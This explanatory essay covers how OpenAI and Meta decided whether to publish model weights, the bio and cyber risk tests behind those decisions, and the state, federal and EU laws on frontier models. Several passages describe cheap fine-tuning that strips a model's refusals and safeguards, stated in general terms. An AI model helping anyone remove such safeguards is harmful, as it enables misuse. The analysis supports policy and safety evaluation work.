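OpenAI showed an early draft to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined, for example, to run every test with software that samples many answers and picks the best, because it expected little further gain.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and classed six as urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six, including extra training on laboratory errors and clearer reporting of refusals. METR was only partly satisfied with OpenAI's response to the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI described its decision as "a holistic process" and later told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not reveal them.

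This gap is serious because much of the study's reassurance depends on o3 being below High. METR pointed out that o3 had already passed the expert standard in three of four biology tests. It fell short on ProtocolQA, which asks models to find mistakes in published laboratory procedures. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop that test from its thresholds because it is an imperfect measure of real laboratory work. OpenAI kept it as a unique safety signal and added the test with the 52 unpublished procedures, on which o3 also fell short. Outsiders still can't tell how much better o3 would have had to do for OpenAI to call it High.

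METR's role was limited. It could recommend only what OpenAI could do in 14 business days, and it did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or the possibility that a biology company would heavily retrain the model for legitimate work and then publish the retrained version. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review. OpenAI asked for one substantive deletion, which METR says did not alter its conclusions.

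### Why the result does not cover a stronger model

The cybersecurity failures show most clearly why OpenAI couldn't use this study to justify publishing a better model. Most of them came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools, ignoring useful hints and giving up on promising approaches. Fine-tuning on 264 challenges did not fix these weaknesses, but a model with better general abilities would start without many of them, and the same inexpensive fine-tuning might then make it good at cyberattacks. The study measured how much an attacker could add to gpt-oss, so the developer of a stronger model has to repeat the experiment.

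A developer also can't use the comparison with o3 to infer that a model that outperforms o3 is below High. The developer must measure that model against the threshold directly. OpenAI was already treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, a month before it published gpt-oss.

The finding on marginal risk also depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat in SecureBio's assessment. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during testing, and OpenAI used their results to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. If OpenAI had finished testing a few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like a bigger step. Each release therefore makes the next easier to justify. Because such small steps can add up, Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute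 risk too. They expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold if progress continued, and that safe releases would then require new methods, such as weights that resist harmful fine-tuning.

Even for gpt-oss, the result isn't permanent, because it covers only the fine-tuning methods OpenAI knew in 2025, and the weights will still be available when people develop better methods.

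### Safety or money

OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to keep its flagship models closed, so its motive can't be inferred from that decision. Cases where safety and commercial interest favor different choices are better evidence of its motive.

The emails of 2015 and 2016 are good evidence that OpenAI's safety concerns were sincere, since the founders planned to withhold dangerous work before they had anything to sell. The full release of GPT-2 also fits a safety policy. OpenAI looked for misuse, found none and published the weights, even though it had a for-profit arm by then.

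OpenAI's decision to keep withholding GPT-3's weights is harder to explain on safety grounds. By 2023 other developers had published the weights of stronger models, so releasing GPT-3's would have added little risk by the standard OpenAI later applied to gpt-oss. The company may have wanted to protect its training methods, or it may have seen no benefit in releasing an old model.

A company concerned only with safety, or only with its market position, might have released gpt-oss as OpenAI did. OpenAI spent money on a safety test that could have stopped the release, then gave away a model close to one it was charging for. But it did so when Chinese open-weight models were attracting users and after its chief executive had publicly regretted its policy, and it kept its best model for paying customers.

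A clearer test would be a model that OpenAI wanted to publish for commercial reasons but held back because it failed the worst-case study, or one that passed but would have cost the company a lot of revenue to give away. There is no public record of either. If OpenAI published its thresholds before testing, as METR asked, outsiders could judge its decisions without knowing its motive, by checking whether a model it kept closed had exceeded them.

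## Meta, from Llama to Muse Spark: why one company opened, closed and partly reopened

OpenAI earns its money by selling access to models, so it can lose customers if it publishes one. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns nearly all of its money from advertising. From 2023 to 2025 it gave away the weights of its main language models. In April 2026 it launched a model called Muse Spark and kept the weights secret. Six months later it published a version of Muse Spark, three days after announcing a stronger model that it kept closed.

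### From a leak to deliberate release

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and the licence excluded commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights through a file-sharing network. Meta tried to have copies taken down but could not recall the model.

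Outsiders began building on LLaMA within days. In March a team at Stanford University fine-tuned the smallest version on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The result, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than the original and cost less than $600 to make. Other programmers wrote software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. In June two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how the company had weighed the risk of fraud, malware and harassment. Meta had therefore seen how much unpaid work outsiders would do on a language model, and had faced political objections, before it chose to publish one for general use.

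Meta published Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and allowed commercial use, but companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence. This limit affected only a handful of Meta's largest competitors. Llama 3.1 followed on 23 July 2024. Its largest version had 405 billion parameters, and Meta presented it as a match for the best closed models of the time. The new licence also let developers train other models on Llama's answers, while many developers of closed models forbid such use of their own models' answers.

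Zuckerberg defended the policy the same day in a public letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. He also wanted Meta to avoid depending on a competitor's model, after years of building apps under Apple's rules for the iPhone. On security, he argued that foreign spies could probably steal closed weights anyway. He expected governments and large institutions to keep malicious users in check by running the same models with more computing power. That argument, like one Greg Brockman made at OpenAI in 2016, works only if defence can keep pace with attack.

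Zuckerberg's support for publishing models was always conditional. In an April 2024 interview, he said that Meta would not publish a model if a qualitative change in its abilities made that irresponsible.

### Making a complement cheap

Two goods are complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as when cheaper petrol makes people more willing to buy cars. In a 2002 essay, the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that technology companies try to drive down the price of their products' complements. Google, for example, gives away the Android operating system and earns money from the searches people make on their phones.

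Meta sells advertising space, and language models complement it. They can help people create posts, help businesses write advertisements and answer customers, and give users another reason to stay in Meta's apps. If models are cheap, people and businesses use them more, and Meta can sell more advertising.

Publishing a model can also reduce Meta's own costs. Suppose the company spends $10 billion a year on running models in its apps, and outside programmers find a way to run its published model 5 per cent more cheaply. Meta would save $500 million a year, which would more than cover the cost of a model that took $300 million to develop. It would give up whatever it could have earned by selling access, but that is almost nothing if it had no plans to sell access. A developer with the same savings but $5 billion of sales at risk would be unwise to publish its model.

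The policy also hurts Meta's competitors. Customers won't pay much for a closed model if a free one is nearly as good, so companies that depend on selling access have less money for their next model. This works even if Meta's model isn't the best, as long as it is good enough to limit what others can charge.

But the theory explains why Meta wants models to be cheap better than it explains why Meta should supply them. Once DeepSeek and Alibaba were publishing good models, prices would fall whether or not Meta published its own, and Meta could use the Chinese models too. Meta still had to publish its own models if it wanted outsiders to improve its design, but that depended on developers choosing Llama. In March 2025 Zuckerberg said people had downloaded Llama a billion times, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. Many developers didn't want the version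 Meta released a few weeks later.

### Llama 4 and the caution of July 2025

In early April 2025 Meta published two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which it was using to help train the other two. Developers were disappointed and accused Meta of manipulating its test results, which Meta denied. It had submitted a version of Maverick to a popular public ranking that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one people could download. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, Maverick scored 18 and Scout 13 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Muse Spark scored 52 on the same index a year later.

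Zuckerberg reorganised the company's AI work. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for about half of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, described the division's first model, Muse Spark, as an early sign of whether the whole investment would succeed.

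On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published an essay on "personal superintelligence", his term for very capable AI that serves each person's own aims. He wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks. Nolan took this as a sign that the company might publish less (*Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, 2025). On a call with investors that day, Zuckerberg also said that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, so publishing them might mainly help competitors. He added that safety concerns would grow as AI approached superintelligence.

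In December 2025, reports said Meta's next model, code-named Avocado, might be closed. Ferra.ru's *ИИ-модели Meta откажутся от открытого исходного кода* (2025) relayed these reports and added that Meta had dismissed hundreds of people from FAIR, its older research laboratory. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist and a prominent advocate of open source, was also about to leave. Meta therefore had fewer senior people likely to argue for releasing the new model openly.

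### What Meta now had to lose

Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, largely on AI infrastructure. Relative to its size, it planned to spend more on AI in 2026 than Google, Microsoft or Amazon did, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Mint. Those three companies can rent out spare computing capacity through their large cloud businesses. Meta got 97.6 per cent of its 2025 revenue from advertising, so its investors had more reason to ask how AI would pay for itself.

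Much of this computing serves Meta's own apps and would be useful whether or not the company published anything. But higher training costs weaken the case for giving models away. In the example above, a saving of $500 million a year more than covers the cost of a $300 million model. If the next model costs $2 billion and Meta replaces it after a year, the same saving covers only a quarter of the cost.

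Meta also began looking for revenue that free copies of its models could threaten. Mint reported that Meta was testing subscriptions of $4 a month on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, and one of $7.99 for its Meta AI chatbot in some countries. Analysts at Truist Securities thought subscriptions could bring in as much as $20 billion a year by 2030. That is a bold forecast, since Meta's revenue from everything except advertising was below $5 billion in 2025. To earn $5 billion a year from the chatbot alone, Meta would need about 52 million people paying $7.99 a month. Fewer people would pay if other companies could offer the same model for less.

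Selling access to developers conflicted more directly with releasing the weights. At Muse Spark's launch, Meta offered an API only to selected partners. In July 2026 it opened the API for the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, to outside developers. Once Meta was selling access, a third-party host with a copy of the weights would be a competitor, as it would be for OpenAI.

Meta still sold AI cheaply after closing the model. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Muse Spark 1.1 cost less than most models of similar ability. It also quoted Zuckerberg's complaint that other laboratories' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins". Because Meta can subsidise the service from advertising, it can push down its competitors' prices while keeping the weights, the customers and control over access. The complement strategy therefore gives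 Meta a reason to make AI cheap, which it can now do without publishing its best model.

### The closed launch and the biological explanation

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 in its own app and website. It scored among the top five models on the Artificial Analysis index but was weaker at coding and long autonomous tasks. DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* called the launch a pivot away from Meta's open-weight strategy. Meta did not present the change as permanent, though. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg said on launch day that the Muse family would include new open source models.

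Wang later gave a safety reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. He told Bloomberg that the model had set off high-risk warnings early in training, "particularly around bio risk", as Mint reported. He argued that keeping the model inside Meta's products would let the company add safeguards that would not exist once the weights were public.

Meta had adopted a rule of this kind more than a year earlier. In February 2025 it published a Frontier AI Framework with two categories of dangerous model, high-risk and critical-risk. CDO Magazine's *Meta Unveils AI Framework, Sets Boundaries on Release of High-Risk AI Systems* (2025) reported that Meta considered both too dangerous for open release. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, gave the same reading but described the framework's commitments as very general. Wang's explanation therefore can't be dismissed as one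 Meta invented after deciding to close the model.

The revised version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is more specific. A model is high-risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of several defined scenarios. In one, a small group with little or moderate skill succeeds at complex biological or chemical work. Meta may release a high-risk model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". For open weights, it must also consider attackers who retrain the model. Meta is therefore supposed to train the model on the dangerous subject before publishing it, to estimate the most an attacker could do with it. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in much the same way.

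### What Meta's tests found

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, supports the claim that the model was risky. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark without safeguards would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack, so it classed the model as high-risk. Muse Spark was also much more capable than the last model Meta had given away, Llama 4 Maverick, published a year earlier. On a test of practical problem-solving in virology laboratories, Muse Spark scored 49.7 per cent, well above the experts' baseline, while Maverick scored 26.1 per cent.

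Meta and the British company Faculty also designed tasks around the steps that would otherwise stop an attacker. Sixteen tasks were biological, 15 were chemical, and 13 covered practical matters such as planning and avoiding detection. Specialists wrote a marking scheme for each task. If an answer earned at least half the points, Meta called it "possibly enabling", meaning it might help a real attacker past that step.

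Meta gave the same tasks to three open-weight models, which it did not name. The strongest, Model A, was close to the best open-weight models available. Model A reached the "possibly enabling" mark on 9 of the 16 biological tasks, and Muse Spark reached it on 8. Muse Spark reached the mark on 10 of the 15 chemical tasks, and Model A on 8. Both models reached it on 12 of the 13 practical tasks. The other two open-weight models did much worse on the biological and chemical tasks.

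These figures are very uncertain. There were few tasks, the specialists disagreed about how to score some of them, and none of the models had internet access or other tools. Meta also used Model A to mark every answer, including Model A's own, which may have favoured it. But if the results are roughly right, publishing Muse Spark might have added little risk, even though the absolute risk was high, because a biological attacker could already get most of the same help from a model that was free to download.

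Meta's framework mostly rules out justifying a release by arguing that it adds little risk beyond existing models. The framework covers outcomes that people could not bring about without general-purpose AI, so the existence of another dangerous model does not make an outcome acceptable. OpenAI, by contrast, partly justified releasing gpt-oss by comparing it with Chinese models that people could already download. Meta's rule prevents each release from being used to justify the next, but Meta may withhold a useful model while an attacker uses someone else's.

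The safeguards around Muse Spark were also much stronger than those in the open-weight models Meta tested. On a set of 501 biological prompts, Meta's chatbot refused 98 per cent of the harmful ones, while Kimi K2.5 refused 21 per cent and DeepSeek R1 refused 13 per cent. Meta also monitored users for persistent misuse. These measures are a good reason to prefer a hosted release for a model with these abilities.

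### Muse Spark Open

In August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, and Wang said the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would follow. Zuckerberg set out his views on advanced AI in an essay that month. He has argued that a small number of companies should not control the technology, as CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* noted. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October.

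The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion, about 5 per cent, for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, many layers are divided into 256 parts, and the model chooses eight of them for each token. This reduces the computing needed for an answer, but the machine must still hold all the weights. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), two Apple Mac Studio computers with the largest available memory can run it together. They are expensive for a household, but a small company or a criminal group could afford them.

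Wang called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date, though the wider market was mostly Chinese. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, placed it above Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but behind GLM-5.3, released in August, and Kimi K3, released in July. He estimated that more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been ahead of the best Western one without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection. The news site Arab48 (2026) reported that, in Meta's own results, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test to Kimi K3's 85, but did better than Kimi K3 on a test of choosing and using software tools. By early December, Amazon's Ergo had overtaken Muse Spark Open as the leading American open-weight model.

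Meta gave the published version extra safety training to make it harder to misuse, since it can run without the safeguards of a hosted service. Lambert thought it was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with this training added, which lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point. Some observers had suspected a larger drop because they compared it with the newer Muse Spark 1.3. In the model card (its documentation for users), Meta recommends that anyone who deploys the model add further safeguards, which responsible companies may do but people who want to use it for an attack won't.

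Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reported that Meta said the model had met the thresholds of its internal risk framework. If Meta applied the framework as written, this is a strong assurance, because the model should have remained at moderate risk even after an attacker retrained it. But according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the company could not rule out high risk for the model's predecessor, before safeguards, in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If version 1.2 was at least as capable, the assurance depends on how well the extra training survives fine-tuning, which OpenAI's researchers had used to remove almost all of gpt-oss's refusals.

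The licence also restricts how the model can be used. As Lambert reads it, a company with revenue of more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model. Products must display the words "Built with Muse", and users must accept a list of prohibited uses. These terms also cover the model's outputs and models derived from it, although the licence allows internal research and applications. Because of conditions like these, the model is not open source in the strict sense, and a developer can lose the exemptions that the European Union's AI Act gives to open source models.

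The revenue limit of $240 million a year fits Meta's new commercial position. Llama 2's limit of 700 million users kept the model from a few giant competitors, whereas the revenue limit covers many ordinary large companies and the bigger third-party hosts. Lambert notes that other open-weight developers use similar terms to claim a share of the revenue when hosts sell access. Meta may therefore earn something from copies that other companies host, if they obey the licence. Lambert expects many to ignore parts of it and Meta to pursue only serious violations.

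Meta kept its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, out of the release. It had announced them on 12 October and offers them only through its own services. Lambert ranked their performance on standard tests behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

The commercial explanation fits more of this history. Zuckerberg was worried about helping competitors in July 2025, before Meta had a strong model to protect. Meta kept Muse Spark closed while it was the company's best model and was meant to support new products, then published a version once the company had something better to sell. The biological explanation accounts for the April decision, but Muse Spark's knowledge of biology was no less dangerous in October. That explanation covers the later release only if Meta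 had found safeguards that work in a downloaded copy or changed its estimate of the danger.

Each reason may also have been sufficient by itself. In Mint's account, Wang says the decision was not purely commercial, which allows for both. Meta's test results make his worry believable, but they can't show whether Meta would have published a safer Muse Spark.

The dates of Meta's internal decisions would help in judging Wang's explanation. If Meta had planned to publish the model until it saw the results of a biological test, his explanation would be much stronger. If it had already chosen a closed release when training began, the results would at most have confirmed that choice. The press reports of December 2025 don't settle this, because Wang did not say when in early training the warnings appeared.

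According to its April report, Meta did not test what attackers could achieve by retraining Muse Spark, because it assumed that users would not have the weights. Meta's framework required that test for any model whose weights it was considering releasing. Meta had therefore probably ruled out an open release before it finished evaluating the model, though early warnings about biological risks could have been the reason.

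The most useful evidence would be the results of the same retraining test on Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder. If Wonder became dangerous and Muse Spark Open did not, safety would explain why Meta published only one of them. If both stayed below the high-risk threshold, Meta's reason for withholding Wonder would more likely be commercial. If Muse Spark Open crossed the threshold, Meta would have broken its own rule by publishing it. In its framework, Meta commits to a risk report for every major release, open or closed, and to an updated report when a closed model becomes open. Meta says it applies the same standards to open and closed models.

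## SB 1047 and the laws that followed

Meta sets its own threshold for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a very large model, open or closed, if it carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state laws that followed mostly require developers to disclose how they manage risk and let them decide what to release.

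### How SB 1047 would have worked

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Even the leading open-weight model that summer, the largest Llama 3.1, fell well below the computing threshold, since Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train it.

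Before training such a model, the developer would have had to secure the weights, build the ability to shut the model down and write a safety protocol that an outsider could check. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

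The duty extended to modified copies, which the bill called derivatives. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations became the developer of a new model, with the duties that entailed. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible, and its tests had to consider what other people could do by modifying the model, including by removing its safeguards. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily a year later, when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. But the bill's final wording was clumsy, and a court could have read the definition of a derivative as excluding any fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million, including the cheap jobs that remove a model's refusals.

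Early versions of the shutdown duty alarmed open-source developers, who asked how they could switch off copies on other people's machines. Lawmakers amended it to cover only the training runs, models and derivatives that a developer controlled. The final bill also required companies that rented out large computing clusters to be able to cut off any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. This requirement would have reached some downloaded copies, but not those on a criminal's hardware.

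The state's attorney general could sue a developer for violating these rules, for example by failing to take reasonable care, but not for harm alone. If the violation caused death, injury or damage, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30 per cent for a later violation. A court could also award damages.

A hypothetical Californian company is about to publish the weights of a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and $300 million of computing to train. The company earns $3 billion a year, and over the past three years it has taken in $7 billion and spent $12 billion on AI. Its own tests suggest that a fine-tuned copy could help a small group disable a city's water supply. Under SB 1047, the company would have had to judge whether that risk was reasonable, knowing that it could not monitor users after publication. If it published carelessly and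 an attack followed, it would have faced a penalty of up to $30 million and possibly much higher damages. The bill would have voided any licence terms that shifted this liability to users.

### The open-source objection and the veto

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not predict or control. She also thought programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might switch off. Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill too, partly because they expected it to discourage companies from publishing weights.

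Wiener replied that the bill did not affect start-ups or academics, since almost none of them could spend $100 million training one model. He pointed to the amended shutdown duty and to the rule that made anyone who heavily fine-tuned a model responsible for their own version. He also argued that people harmed by a carelessly released model could already sue its developer for negligence, so the bill mainly spelled out what care developers had to take.

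The amendments removed a duty that no open-weight developer could have met, but kept the main burden, which was to consider before publication what strangers might do with the model. Open and closed developers faced the same standard, but a closed developer could meet it by monitoring use and banning accounts. The bill would therefore have effectively banned publishing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model.

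Some such effect is unavoidable in any law meant to prevent catastrophes. When the same argument returned in 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law can't deal with catastrophic risk if it lets anyone publish any open model, whatever the government concludes about it. But "unreasonable risk" may still have been too vague a standard for a company to plan around, and a cautious legal department might have blocked releases that a court would have allowed.

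Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting. He did not base the veto on harm to open source.

The criticism of the threshold is stronger now that small models match the best models of a year earlier. But it is a reason to regulate by capability, which an earlier version of the bill partly did. That version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, also covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations. Lawmakers dropped that test and added the $100 million minimum, so that small developers could more easily know they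 were exempt. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a law with the same computing threshold and much lighter duties, so the threshold alone probably does not explain the veto.

### The NTIA's advice to monitor

In July 2024, two months before the veto, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a study of open weights that President Joe Biden had ordered in October 2023. In the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting the open-weight models of the time, but also too little to rule out restrictions on later ones. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with indicators of particular risks, and act if the indicators worsened.

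The NTIA's test was marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing technology, including closed models, already poses. SB 1047 had a narrower version of this idea. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, unless the only other source was another covered model. Suppose a Californian company releases a model after a foreign rival has published an equally large one that gives the same help with attacks on water systems. The new release adds little risk by the NTIA's test, but under SB 1047 the company could not have used the rival's model as an excuse.

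If the government discovers a danger by watching what people do with a published model, it can restrict only the next one. The NTIA's advice works better if officials test closed models first and treat them as a warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. A capability lag of three to six months leaves little time to pass a law, so the government would need to have the power to act already when the evidence arrived, and the NTIA's report didn't give it that power.

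### Europe's exemption

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, with lighter requirements for open-source models. Developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

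The exemption also excludes the most capable models. Constantin (2026) explained in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that it doesn't cover models the Act classifies as carrying systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The company's model, at 20 times the European threshold, would not qualify for the exemption, however permissive its licence.

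The company would not need permission to publish the model in Europe, but it would have to notify the European Commission, test the model against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect its systems and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. This company's maximum fine would be $90 million. The Commission can also demand that a developer withdraw a model, but withdrawing an open-weight model removes only the official download.

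### California and New York choose disclosure

Newsom signed California's SB 53 exactly one year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two laws share most of their definitions, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a catastrophic risk as one involving deaths, serious injuries or major property damage. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

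The Californian company would have to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It would also have to publish a report on the new model, with a summary of its risk assessment, by the time it released the weights. It would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days under California's law and within 72 hours under New York's. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York.

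Neither California's law nor New York's prohibits a dangerous release. A company could report that a modified copy of its model might help someone attack a water system, and then publish the weights. New York's legislature originally passed a bill that prohibited such releases, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a replacement close to California's text.

SB 53 can still stop a release indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If the company had promised not to release a model with this ability, publishing it would break the law. This requirement also strengthens Meta's commitment to test what attackers could achieve by retraining a model. But the law also gives developers a reason to promise less, and a $1 million fine is small for a company this large. The main benefit is that outsiders can see the promise and complain when the company weakens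 it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than any other bill before Congress. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and sorts developers by size. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin said it would affect only a handful of companies, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). A developer must pass both the revenue and spending limits, so an open-weight start-up that spends heavily but earns little would avoid most of the duties.

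The Californian company is very large by this definition. It would have to publish a report on the model and its risks before or at release. If it had offered the model only through its own service, publishing the weights would count as a "substantial modification" and require a new report. A licensed outside organisation would assess the company at least every six months to judge whether it had reduced catastrophic risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them.

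The Secretary of Commerce could also act quickly to suspend or restrict a release by any frontier developer, whatever its size, if he found an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. An order would matter most to the company if it came before publication.

The bill treats marginal risk much as SB 1047 did, but more strictly. A developer may discount information that is publicly accessible in similar form, but not if the only other source is another general-purpose model. However, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that help from a competitor's downloadable model is already public, so a court might have to decide how to reconcile the two clauses.

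No committee had passed the bill by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte.

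Much of the rewriting concerns state law. The July text would permanently bar states from imposing new duties on developers over risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. That would displace central parts of SB 53 and RAISE, even if the federal government did little to enforce its own rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that on 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let stricter state laws survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to the same outlet's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

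### A bill to promote American open models

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to find out what prevents people from using American open models and to help remove those barriers, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The department would also assess leading models from "foreign adversaries" for censorship, data security and help with weapons, and publish comparisons with American ones. The Act would not require the Californian company to do anything before publishing, and it would not ban Chinese models, a step the White House considered taking by executive action in July.

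Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the bill on 27 August, and a House subcommittee passed it five days later. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *H.R. 10152* (2026), still lists it as in committee. The bill's premise is that if people are going to use open-weight models anyway, the United States is better off if they use American ones. That may be right, but where a model was made doesn't affect what a criminal can do with a copy, and the bill doesn't call for any safety test of the American models it would promote.

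### When someone else changes the copy

Suppose the company complies with all these laws and publishes its model. Someone else then downloads it, spends $5,000 on fine-tuning to remove its refusals, and posts the result online. That person would have no developer duties under any of the laws or bills.

SB 1047 would have treated the stranger as a developer only if they spent more than $10 million modifying the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. For this model, that threshold is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly $100 million of computing at the price the company paid. The duties in the California and New York laws and the FRONTIER Act apply only to people who have done frontier-scale training themselves.

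The FRONTIER Act comes closest to dealing with the problem. An emergency order would automatically cover fine-tuned versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs after the order. But it would bind only the company, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act together with them, so it would not reach a stranger working alone. A website that kept offering the file after receiving notice might count as acting with the company, though the company could have ended its own involvement long before.

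The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require large providers to be able to cut off a dangerous model, but only the copies they host. Mowshowitz observed that open-weight models fall outside the bill because they cannot have a kill switch. As with SB 1047's amended shutdown duty, the exemption is fair to developers, who can't shut down copies they don't control, but it leaves the public unprotected in the case where a shutdown might be most useful.

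Lowering the thresholds would not solve the problem. A rule that covered a $5,000 fine-tuning job would also cover hospitals, universities and thousands of hobbyists, and someone planning an attack would ignore it. Criminal law already applies to attackers, and governments can add offences for particular modifications, as Britain did for models adapted to make child abuse imagery. Such laws can deter people, and courts can punish offenders if the police find them.

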